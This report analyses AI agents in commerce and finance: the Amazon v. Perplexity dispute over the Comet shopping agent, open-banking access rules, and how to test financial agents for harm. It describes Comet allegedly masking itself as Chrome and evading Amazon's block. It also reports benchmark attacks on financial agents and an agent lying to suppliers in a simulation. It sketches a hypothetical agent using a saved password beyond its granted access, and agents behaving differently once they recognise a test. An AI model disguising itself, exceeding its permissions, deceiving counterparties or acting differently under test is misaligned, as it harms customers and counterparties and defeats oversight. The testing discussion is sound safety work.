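Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step. Only the browser contacts Amazon, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity.

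A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the agent from a person. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release, and repeated afterwards, that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity evaded it within 24 hours by updating Comet. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string. In its October *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", and in November it sued.

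### The right to refuse and the right to a helper

Amazon argues that a customer can't give another company permission to enter Amazon's computers. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, quotes Amazon's complaint as claiming a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". Amazon relies on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the company Power sent messages through Facebook with users' consent. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. Amazon also says it needs to identify agents to protect its customers, which is plausible, since a shop can't restrict a faulty agent it can't recognise.

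Perplexity replies that the customer enters Amazon's site and Comet is only the software, like Apple's Safari when it fills in a saved address at checkout. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), the company also argues that Amazon's legal interpretation would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users choose to install. Amazon competes with Comet through its own shopping assistant, Rufus. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Rufus produced nearly $12 billion in extra annualised sales in 2025 and that Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents.

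Those blocks weaken Amazon's argument that agents should identify themselves. Identification makes customers easier to protect, but an agent that identifies itself is also likely to lose access. Developers would have less reason to hide their agents if Amazon had to admit any that met published security standards. Amazon would then lose the right to refuse a competitor's agent that met those standards.

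*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson defended that right by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app sells a restaurant's food through its own service, while Comet helps someone who already has an Amazon account. But that person has agreed to Amazon's conditions, which require agents to identify themselves.

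### What the courts decided

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 9 | A district court temporarily bars Comet's agent from Amazon's protected systems |
| Mid-March | The appeals court pauses the ban before it takes effect |
| August 4 | The appeals court cancels the ban and returns the case to the district court |
| September 10 | The appeals court leaves its August decision in place |

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

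The district judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the case was close but sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' private accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) describes her order as temporary while the two sides argued the case. She also told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

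The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed, concluding that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool. The law punishes "whoever" gains access illegally, which means a person or a company, so the Assistant itself couldn't break it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges held that this alone didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. *Power Ventures* didn't settle the question because the court there had assumed access without discussing it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary Comet users accomplices to a crime.

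The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered the resulting damage to its reputation too abstract. They also found it unclear how far customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon for a worse shopping experience. On security, only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

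The decision in Amazon's case against Perplexity covers only the Assistant's use of Amazon, on the evidence in this case. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Judge Smith leaves open other legal claims against Perplexity, as well as Amazon's power to set terms for its customers. A court might also rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's servers, since the developer's computers would then contact the shop directly.

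Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused to change its decision. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The appeals court decided only whether to ban Comet while the case continues, and the case is now back in the district court.

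Amazon can also block agents without a court order if it can detect them. On September 20 it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details from secure storage without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

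### Two ways into a bank account

An agent can reach a customer's bank data with the customer's password or through an interface that the bank provides.

A customer can let an agent into a bank account by giving the login details to the agent's provider. The provider's software signs in to the bank's website, enters any one-time code that the customer passes on, and copies the figures from the pages. This is called screen scraping, and to the bank it looks like an ordinary visit by the customer. The customer's surest way to stop the agent is to change the password.

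With a permissioned interface, the agent sends the customer to the bank's own site. The customer signs in there, sees what data the agent is requesting, and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then gives the provider a token, a code that works only for those accounts and that kind of data. The provider includes the token in each request, and the bank checks it before answering. The customer can cancel the token without changing their password.

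| | Shared password | Permissioned interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Everything the customer sees after signing in | The accounts and data the customer chose |
| What the agent can do | Often anything the customer can do, including payments | Read the data, unless the customer also allows payments |
| What the bank learns | That the customer seems to have signed in | Which company is asking, for what, and how often |

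The interface protects the customer better, but it also lets the bank see which rival services the customer uses. Companies such as Plaid, which connect apps to banks, may receive the data as well. With a browser agent like Comet, the customer can sign in without revealing the password, but if the agent takes a screenshot of the page, everything on it goes to the developer.

In October 2026, JPMorgan said it would not allow outside agents into its systems unless it had vetted them, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that other major banks are also trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts and that lawyers expect lawsuits.

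### Who may ask for the data, and who pays

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) gives American customers a right to their financial data. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) notes that the right extends to customers' "agents, trustees, or representatives". An agent in this legal sense is a person or company, so an AI agent's access would depend on whether the company providing it qualifies.

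In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule implementing section 1033. The rule required banks to give the data free of charge to companies that customers authorised, and limited those companies to what the customer's chosen service reasonably needed. Banks sued, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky blocked the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsiders it.

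CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) covers four issues: who counts as a representative, whether banks can charge, data security and privacy. DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025) explains that the agency may limit representatives to those with a legal duty to act in the consumer's best interest. That would help protect consumers from an agent that steered them towards its developer's products, but it would also exclude small providers that couldn't bear the legal risk.

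The CFPB sent a replacement open banking rule to the White House for review in August 2026, before publishing its contents (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). The agency was reportedly considering letting banks charge for data access after a certain number of free requests (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

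Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for data access after a dispute in 2025. JPMorgan found that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions, which supports its complaint that other companies use its systems heavily. The other requests may still have served customers, since a budgeting app may need to update balances while its user is asleep.

Suppose a bank allows 100 free requests a month and charges one cent for each request after that. An agent that checks a balance every hour makes 720 requests in 30 days, which costs its provider $6.20. Checking once a day would be free. A fee like this discourages unnecessary requests, but it also applies to hourly checks made to prevent an overdraft. The bank's own assistant would be exempt, so a fee well above the cost of answering a request could protect the bank from competition.

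The European Union and Britain have gone further in giving customers access. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a company authorised or registered to read payment accounts can do so with the customer's explicit consent. It must identify itself to the bank, open only the accounts the customer chose, and use the data only for the service the customer requested. The bank can't require the company to sign a contract with it first, which in practice prevents the bank from charging for this basic access. EU technical standards normally limit a company to accessing the data four times a day when the customer isn't actively asking for it.

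These rules require the visitor to identify itself, as Amazon wants Perplexity to do, but they also take away the bank's general power to refuse access. They cover only payment accounts, not mortgages or pensions. In 2023 the European Commission proposed extending access to many other financial products and letting the companies that hold the data ask for reasonable compensation.

### What customers and competitors gain

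An agent with account data can find a forgotten subscription, warn of an overdraft or compare loans. If it moves $10,000 from an account that pays 0.1% interest to one that pays 4%, the customer earns $390 more a year. The old bank loses a cheap deposit, but it had no right to keep a customer who wanted to leave. Lenders can also use account data to assess people with little credit history.

FinRegLab (2025), a research organisation, told the CFPB that data transfers requested by customers are central to innovation and competition in financial markets. New companies need these transfers because otherwise an established bank knows far more than any rival about what its customers can afford. The Ninth Circuit gave similar reasons for cancelling the ban on Comet, saying the ban would harm consumer choice and needlessly limit a young technology.

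Customers are still cautious about how much access they give agents. Only 35% would let an agent access their saved payment details, according to PYMNTS.

### What access costs everyone else

There is much less evidence of harm from this access than there are predictions of it.

| Harm | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Server load and cost of defences | Amazon spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet | Agents slow a service for other users |
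| Lost advertising and fees | No measured loss | Agents ignore adverts and move customers to cheaper products |
| Exposure of other people's data | Comet sends images of account pages to Perplexity | Someone steals or misuses the data |
| Liability for breaches | No reported payout | Banks pay for leaks that begin with an agent's provider |
| Inferred profiles | Researchers singled out people in card records | Agents routinely infer private facts about customers and their contacts |

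Amazon's spending included many hours of employees' time on tools to detect and block Comet, but this doesn't show that Comet slowed the site. A better agent should put less load on a site for each task. If it opens 10 pages to make a purchase where a weaker one opened 40, the load per purchase falls by three-quarters. But if customers then have it make five times as many purchases, the total load rises by 25%.

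Amazon is likely to lose more advertising revenue as agents improve. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see adverts, but a weak agent might still choose a sponsored product because it appears first. A stronger agent would compare it with the rest, which would benefit shoppers, as well as sellers with good products and small advertising budgets. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. If agents took over 5% of the activity behind that revenue and advertisers paid nothing to reach them, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion a year. The real loss could be much smaller, because Amazon could raise other fees or find another way to charge advertisers for reaching agents.

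An agent that logs in to a customer's account can also expose information about people who never agreed to share it. A bank statement may show a tenant's rent, a joint account holder's purchases, or a friend's name beside a payment for therapy. An Amazon account may contain the home addresses of everyone who has received a gift from the customer. Perplexity doesn't dispute that the Assistant sends it screenshots, but evidence that this has put Amazon's customers at risk is limited. A more capable agent doesn't protect privacy any better if the software sends the whole page regardless of what the agent needs. Removing other people's details before the data leaves the customer's computer would help, even with a less capable agent.

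If a provider leaks the data, its customers may blame the bank, which will have to answer their complaints and replace compromised logins. In 2025 the CFPB sought comments on liability for breaches, among other topics, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. Responsibility for fraudulent payments and trading on secrets that an agent finds in an account are separate issues. A better agent should be harder to trick into revealing data, which should make each connected account safer. But customers may then connect more accounts to it, so one breach at its provider would expose more accounts.

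Profiling is the harm that more capable agents most clearly worsen, because they can infer more from data they already have permission to read. A pharmacy bill, a cancelled gym membership and several taxi rides to a hospital could together suggest an illness that no single payment reveals. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (De Montjoye et al., 2015) examined three months of card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed, and found that knowing the place and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. The study didn't involve agents, but an agent can combine such records with whatever else it finds online.

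Permissioned interfaces offer little protection against these inferences, since they control only which data leave the bank, not what someone concludes from them. The EU and Britain address this directly by limiting the purposes for which the data can be used, but these limits are hard to enforce because a bank can count an agent's requests but can't see what the agent infers from the answers.

A capable agent may also gain access that nobody granted. The 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made unauthorised access by AI agents a practical concern. Suppose a customer wants a loan and asks an agent to collect two years of bank records, but the customer's token covers only 90 days. A weak agent would report that it couldn't finish, but a stronger one might notice that the customer's browser has saved the bank password and use it to get the rest. The customer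 never agreed to that, and the bank's logs would show only that the customer had signed in.

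## What a risk assessment would need to measure

A bank can't tell from its logs that an agent has used a customer's saved password, so the best chance of discovering this is to test the agent beforehand. Researchers have built several safety tests for financial agents since 2025. Most count how often an agent breaks a rule, and hardly any record how much money people on the other side of the transaction lost.

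### What present tests count

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) judged agents by what they did to a set of records instead of by what they wrote. It tested them in 31 simulated workplaces based on real regulatory cases, with tasks such as loan approvals, insurance claims and cross-border transfers. Each workplace had a database that the agent could change and several built-in weaknesses, 107 in total. The researchers tried eight kinds of attack on each weakness, from planted instructions to emotional pressure, and added 107 ordinary requests as a control.

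Attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 6.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. At least one of the eight attack methods worked on 86% of the weaknesses with Qwen3-Max and 26% with Haiku 4.5, so an attacker who can try them all is much more likely to succeed. The filter that caught the most attacks, Meta's LLaMA Guard 4, caught 61.1% of them but also flagged 29.9% of ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate weights all attacks equally, so approving a false $200 claim counts as much as sending $2 million abroad.

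*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced CNFinBench, a test with 29 kinds of task. It includes 321 conversations in which an attacker tries over four turns to talk a model into breaking a rule. Across 22 models, violations rose by 159% in the second turn, so a test that stopped after one refusal would miss many of them. Scores also fell by 15.4 when models had to complete a chain of steps instead of a single step. CNFinBench deducts more points for more serious violations, which comes closer to measuring damage than a pass or fail does, but it doesn't measure who would lose money.

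*Standard Benchmarks Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditing financial agents for risk at three levels. At the model level, auditors look for problems such as invented facts and out-of-date information. At the workflow level, they check whether an early mistake spreads to later steps. At the system level, they check what happens when a data feed fails. A revised version of the paper urges researchers to make a "safety budget" a primary criterion of success.

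To try out the idea, they had five models read records of agents' work, already labelled safe or unsafe, and score the risk from 0 to 100. On money-management tasks, GPT-4o gave the spread of errors an average score of 0.8 in safe records and 38.6 in unsafe ones. But on bank and PayPal tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the safe records as riskier, at 37.5 against 23.3. These scores show how well a model recognises risk in a record, but they don't measure losses. *From Tasks to Teams*, a follow-up by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), extends the audit to interactions within a team of agents.

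Two other tests come closer to measuring harm to particular people. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn investment conversations with eight models, using either accurate or manipulated market data. With manipulated data, 65% to 99% of turns contained recommendations that didn't suit the customer's stated risk tolerance, yet standard quality scores barely changed. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested for data leaks during ordinary work, with no attacker involved (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop is late asks who the supplier is and what it charges. In Singapore's runs, two of the three agents handled the delivery query correctly every time but also broke at least one data protection rule every time.

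| Test | What it counts | Whose loss it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| FinVault | Forbidden actions that attackers obtain | Mostly the firm running the agent, and customers whose data leak |
| CNFinBench | Rule violations, weighted by seriousness | Nobody's in particular |
| Chen and colleagues' audit | Signs of risk in recorded work | Mostly the principal's |
| *Sell Me This Stock* | Unsuitable recommendations | The customer's |
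| Baek and colleagues' tasks | Mishandled data | The principal's and outsiders' |

None of these tests reports losses in money. The bargaining experiments, such as Anthropic's office market, do record what the other side gained or lost, but their purpose was to compare negotiators. A safety test could use the same method.

### Why a good score is not enough

A benchmark score shows how a model performed on someone else's tasks. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can't justify putting a financial system into use. It recommends that a bank examine the data, the design, the performance, the way staff use and oversee the system, and the technical set-up. A correct final answer can hide a forbidden step, such as opening a file the agent had no permission to read. An average score can also hide a rare but severe failure.

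Payzun and colleagues at Prometeia draw on their experience validating AI systems for financial institutions, so they have some interest in banks doing more validation. But Baek and colleagues' results support their argument. The two institutes used the same models, scenarios and scoring criteria, but built their test systems separately. One agent completed Singapore's scenarios correctly and safely in 58.3% of runs in Singapore and 35.0% in South Korea. If changing the test system makes that much difference, moving from a test system to a bank's own software could make at least as much.

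Even validating the whole system would show its effects on counterparties only if the bank chose to measure them. Payzun and colleagues ask for evidence that a system is fit for its intended use, but a purchasing agent intended to cut costs could meet that standard by pressuring suppliers into worse terms.

### A definition of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as the amount by which someone ends up worse off than they would have been under a default decision. They apply the definition to the person an AI system serves, but it works equally well for a counterparty. Let *U*₁ be the counterparty's outcome after the agent's decision and *U*₀ the outcome under the baseline. The expected harm is

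*H* = E[max(0, *U*₀ − *U*₁)]

where E means the average over all cases. Cases in which the counterparty does better count as zero, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. The expected benefit, *B*, is the same formula with *U*₀ and *U*₁ swapped, and the two are related by

E[*U*₁] − E[*U*₀] = *B* − *H*.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients killed by the harsh drug would have lived if untreated, so it harms 10% of patients, while the mild drug harms nobody.

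The chair example at the start of this report works the same way. The strong buying agent cost sellers an average of 40 cents per possible deal, the difference between $4.00 of harm to sellers who would have sold anyway and $3.60 of benefit to new sellers. The harm and benefit figures depend on the strong agent closing all fifty deals that the weak one would have closed. If it closed only thirty of those and fifty others, the average loss would still be 40 cents, but the harm would be $6.40 and the benefit $6.00.

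Average results therefore only narrow the harm to between $4.00 and $6.40. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits of this kind for the harm that an AI system itself expects its decisions to cause. A tester can get a more precise figure by replaying the same deal with both agents, which is possible in a simulation but not in a live market.

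### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a supplier makes a part for $60 and sells it to a firm's agent for $70, gaining $10. Whether the agent has harmed the supplier depends on what would have happened otherwise.

| Baseline | Supplier's gain under the baseline | Harm to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | None |
| A human negotiator, who would have paid $78 | $18 | $8 |
| An agent only as able as the supplier's own, which would have paid $82 | $22 | $12 |

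If harm is measured against no deal, almost every voluntary sale counts as harmless, even one in which the agent lied about a rival's quote. That baseline suits outright fraud better, because the victim would otherwise have kept the money. Comparing the agent with a human negotiator shows what changes when a firm automates its purchasing, although a human's results will become harder to estimate as fewer people do the job. Comparing it with an agent only as able as the supplier isolates the effect of unequal ability, but no supplier has a right to an evenly matched opponent.

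A developer might propose another baseline, in which the firm would otherwise have bought a competitor's agent that bargains just as hard, so the harm is zero. Every developer could make the same argument, and by this measure none of them would have harmed suppliers, even though all suppliers were earning less.

Assessors should choose their baselines before they see the results, and report results against more than one. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard practice. The natural baseline for measuring the effect of an agent's lie is the same agent making the same deal honestly.

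### Seven things to measure

| Measure | Unit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty's gain by capability gap | Dollars per possible deal | Replay the same deals with stronger and weaker agents on each side |
| False statements and broken agreements | Number per 100 deals, and the dollars each one cost | Compare messages with what the agent knew, then repeat with a rule against lying |
| Loss under attack | Dollars per 1,000 attacks, for each party | Let attackers adapt, and put a value on each success |
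| Price impact and correlation of orders | Percentage price change per $1 million sold; correlation from −1 to 1 | Give many agents the same news in a simulated market |
| Data taken beyond need | Unneeded records opened or passed on, per task | Set ordinary tasks with other people's data within reach |
| Time to stop or reverse an action | Seconds to halt; percentage of money recovered within a day | Stop the agent in the middle of a task and try to undo its work |
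| Who bears the loss | Percentage of each loss borne by each party | Trace test losses through refunds, contracts and insurance |

An assessment should test agents at several capability gaps because losses may not grow steadily as the gap widens. A seller might gain $20 against an equal agent, $19 against a slightly better one and $8 against a much better one. Testing only against the slightly better agent would make the risk look small. The gap should be measured in bargaining ability, since a model's general ranking poorly predicts how it bargains.

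A count of lies can mislead if it leaves out how much money each lie cost, because a false quote does more damage on a large order. The tester should also record who lost money, because a broken promise to a rival can save customers money, as it did in the vending simulation.

A risk assessment would need to measure how much money successful attacks take as well as how often attacks succeed. If 5% of attacks on one agent succeed and each success costs $40, the average loss is $2 per attack. If 2% succeed against another agent but each success costs $500, the average loss is $10. Comparing success rates alone would make the second agent look safer, although it loses five times as much per attack.

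For correlation, a useful summary is the number of independent agents that would produce equally large swings in average orders. For *n* agents with equally variable orders and an average correlation of *ρ* between pairs, that number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation between each pair of agents is 0.1, 1,000 agents spread risk only about as well as ten independent ones. A correlation that looks negligible between two agents can therefore remove most of the protection of having a thousand. A tester can find out when this becomes dangerous by adding agents to a simulated market until one piece of news crashes the price, as Wang and Saxena did.

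Tests of data handling need to avoid counting agents as safe just because they are incompetent. An agent that never manages to send an email can't leak anything in one. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded any safety check that an agent didn't get far enough to face, and reported how often this happened. For one agent in South Korea's runs, they excluded 19.1% of the checks on that country's scenarios.

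The time it takes to stop an agent limits the damage it can do. An agent that makes 200 wrong payments a minute, at $50 each, will send $40,000 if stopping it takes four minutes. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting the models' failures.

Who bears the loss from an agent's mistakes affects whether anyone will fix them. A firm that loses $10,000 this way has much more reason to improve its agent than a firm whose suppliers lose the money. The loss can be hard to trace because an agent may depend on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, all run by different companies. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that investigators need to know who authorised an action, what limits applied, how the agent chose the counterparty and whether the service arrived.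 A test can check whether the agent's records contain this information.

These measures shouldn't be combined into a single score, because adding a supplier's lost income to a leaked medical record would hide a judgement about how much each matters.

### An upgrade that looks safer

In an invented example, a firm tests two versions of its purchasing agent on the same 1,000 possible orders, each of which would create a surplus of $100. The old version leaves suppliers $45 of each surplus, and the new version leaves them $30.

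| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Orders completed | 900 | 950 |
| Firm's gain | $49,500 | $66,500 |
| Suppliers' gain | $40,500 | $28,500 |
| Total gain | $90,000 | $95,000 |
| False quotes per 100 completed orders | 1 | 6 |
| Attacks that succeed | 8% | 3% |

The new version earns the firm $17,000 more, creates $5,000 more value in total and resists attacks better, but suppliers gain $12,000 less. Someone who looked only at profit and security would approve it and miss the effect on suppliers.

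If the new version completes all the orders the old one did plus fifty more, the harm measured against the old version is 900 × $15 = $13,500. The extra orders bring suppliers a benefit of 50 × $30 = $1,500. Neither version harms anyone if the baseline is no deal.

The firm could find out how much of the suppliers' loss comes from lying by running the new version again with a rule against false quotes. Suppose it completes the same 950 orders but suppliers now keep $33 on each. The lies were then costing suppliers $3 per order, or $2,850 in total, and the remaining $9,150 of their net loss comes from better bargaining. The firm could keep the rule and still gain $14,150 more than it did with the old version. The test shows how much money is at stake in the bargaining, but not whether suppliers deserve protection from it.

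### What 3,000 clean tests can show

An agent that makes no bad payments in 3,000 tests may still make bad payments in use. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If an agent passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 bad payments a day for an agent that handles a million. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but 3,000 tests can't establish that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

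In Baek and colleagues' study, one agent was tested 60 times in Singapore on Singapore's scenarios and met every safety criterion each time. Sixty runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%. When South Korea's institute ran the same scenarios, the agent failed once in 60 runs.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each one adds new information. If the 3,000 tests were thirty situations repeated a hundred times each, and the agent always acted the same way in the same situation, there would be only thirty independent results, and the limit would be about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Attackers make matters worse by looking for the situations where the agent fails and using them repeatedly.

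Grading can also miss failures. Testers often use another language model to grade the test records because people are too slow to read thousands of them. If that model catches only half of the bad payments, then 3,000 tests with no detected failures show only that the rate of bad payments is probably below about 0.2%.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy et al., 2026) compared an AI grader with finance professionals on the spreadsheets that analysts use to value companies. The AI grader consistently overrated AI-built spreadsheets, even with a detailed marking scheme, although the scheme raised the correlation with the professionals' scores from 0.20 to 0.62. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that leading models could often spot mechanical evidence in a trading agent's records, such as orders that broke the rules, but could still be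 misled by wording. An agent that writes a persuasive explanation could therefore get a better safety grade than it deserves. Graders can avoid some of these errors by checking payments and database records directly.

### Testing again after every update

Three thousand tests without a failure are evidence about the version tested, but the results may not hold for a later one. Payzun and colleagues point out that a newer model can score higher on benchmarks but use tools less reliably or refuse different requests. They recommend retesting after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards, with tests that cover past failures and the riskiest situations. Honesty can also change between versions. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 didn't lie to suppliers but Fable 5 did.

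Rerunning every test after each update would be expensive, and a short set of repeat tests can detect only large changes. If the failure rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, 300 repeat tests would find no failures about 74% of the time. A firm could compensate by first giving the new version a small share of real payments, with low limits, and watching the results before expanding its use.

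Testing one agent reveals little about how thousands would react to the same news. Even tests of teams, as in *From Tasks to Teams*, usually cover agents that work together on one task. Simulations of many agents need a realistic mix of models and instructions, and testers need to repeat them as the mix changes. If half the agents in a market switch to the same new model, the market changes even for a firm that hasn't updated anything.

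### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when it realises that the payments aren't real. Suppose it recognises 40% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only 1,800 of them are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.10% to 0.17%, or about 1,700 bad payments a day if it makes a million. If the agent recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence of how it behaves when payments are real.

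Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse, as it did with Fable 5 in the vending simulation. A tester who doesn't know which effect is larger therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed margin.

Baek and colleagues saw signs that agents had noticed the simulation, despite efforts to make it realistic. The institutes had used the same kinds of software connection as real agents, hidden file paths that would have revealed the test, and adjusted dates to fit each story. Testers can compare runs in which an agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but some agents may notice without mentioning it. Records from real use are a useful check because the deals really happened, but they contain too few rare failures to replace testing.

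### What current rules require

In the European Union, technical standards known as RTS 6 already require investment firms to test a trading algorithm away from live markets before they first use it and after any substantial update. The firm must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. As part of a yearly review, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

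The duty to avoid disorderly trading protects other people in the market, and the power to cancel orders corresponds to part of the sixth measure above. But a system can handle twice the usual number of messages and still sell all its holdings in response to a fake headline. Each firm tests its own algorithms, so no firm has to test what happens when its agents and other firms' agents sell at the same time. The standards also depend on a firm knowing when its algorithm has changed, and it may not know if another company hosts and updates the model.

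American supervisors set out the basic approach to managing risk from bank models in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with actual results, and have people independent of the developers challenge it. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, which took effect in 2024, sets similar expectations for larger banks, including independent validation.

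Both documents define model risk mainly by what can happen to the bank, such as financial loss or damage to its reputation. Under these definitions, a supplier's loss matters only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity for the bank. If a purchasing model predicted that it could pay suppliers 15% less and then did so, it would pass a comparison of its predictions with actual results.

SR 11-7 has no high-risk category, and the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers only some financial ones, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. An agent that trades shares or buys office supplies isn't on the list. Yang and colleagues' claim that both documents classify financial AI systems as high-risk is therefore an overstatement.

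Many financial agents fall outside all these testing rules. A technology company's shopping agent, for example, is neither an investment firm's trading algorithm nor a bank's model. A customer who connects a personal agent to a brokerage account doesn't have to test it, though the broker must still check its orders. American legislators have noticed part of the problem. Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they make correlated decisions.

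Regulators could begin measuring harm to counterparties with data that firms already have. A firm that replaces its purchasing agent knows what it paid each supplier before and after the change. If the order is otherwise the same, any drop in price is the supplier's loss, which can be calculated without knowing the supplier's costs. The firm could separate the agent's effect from ordinary price changes by randomly assigning orders to the old and new agents for a few weeks.
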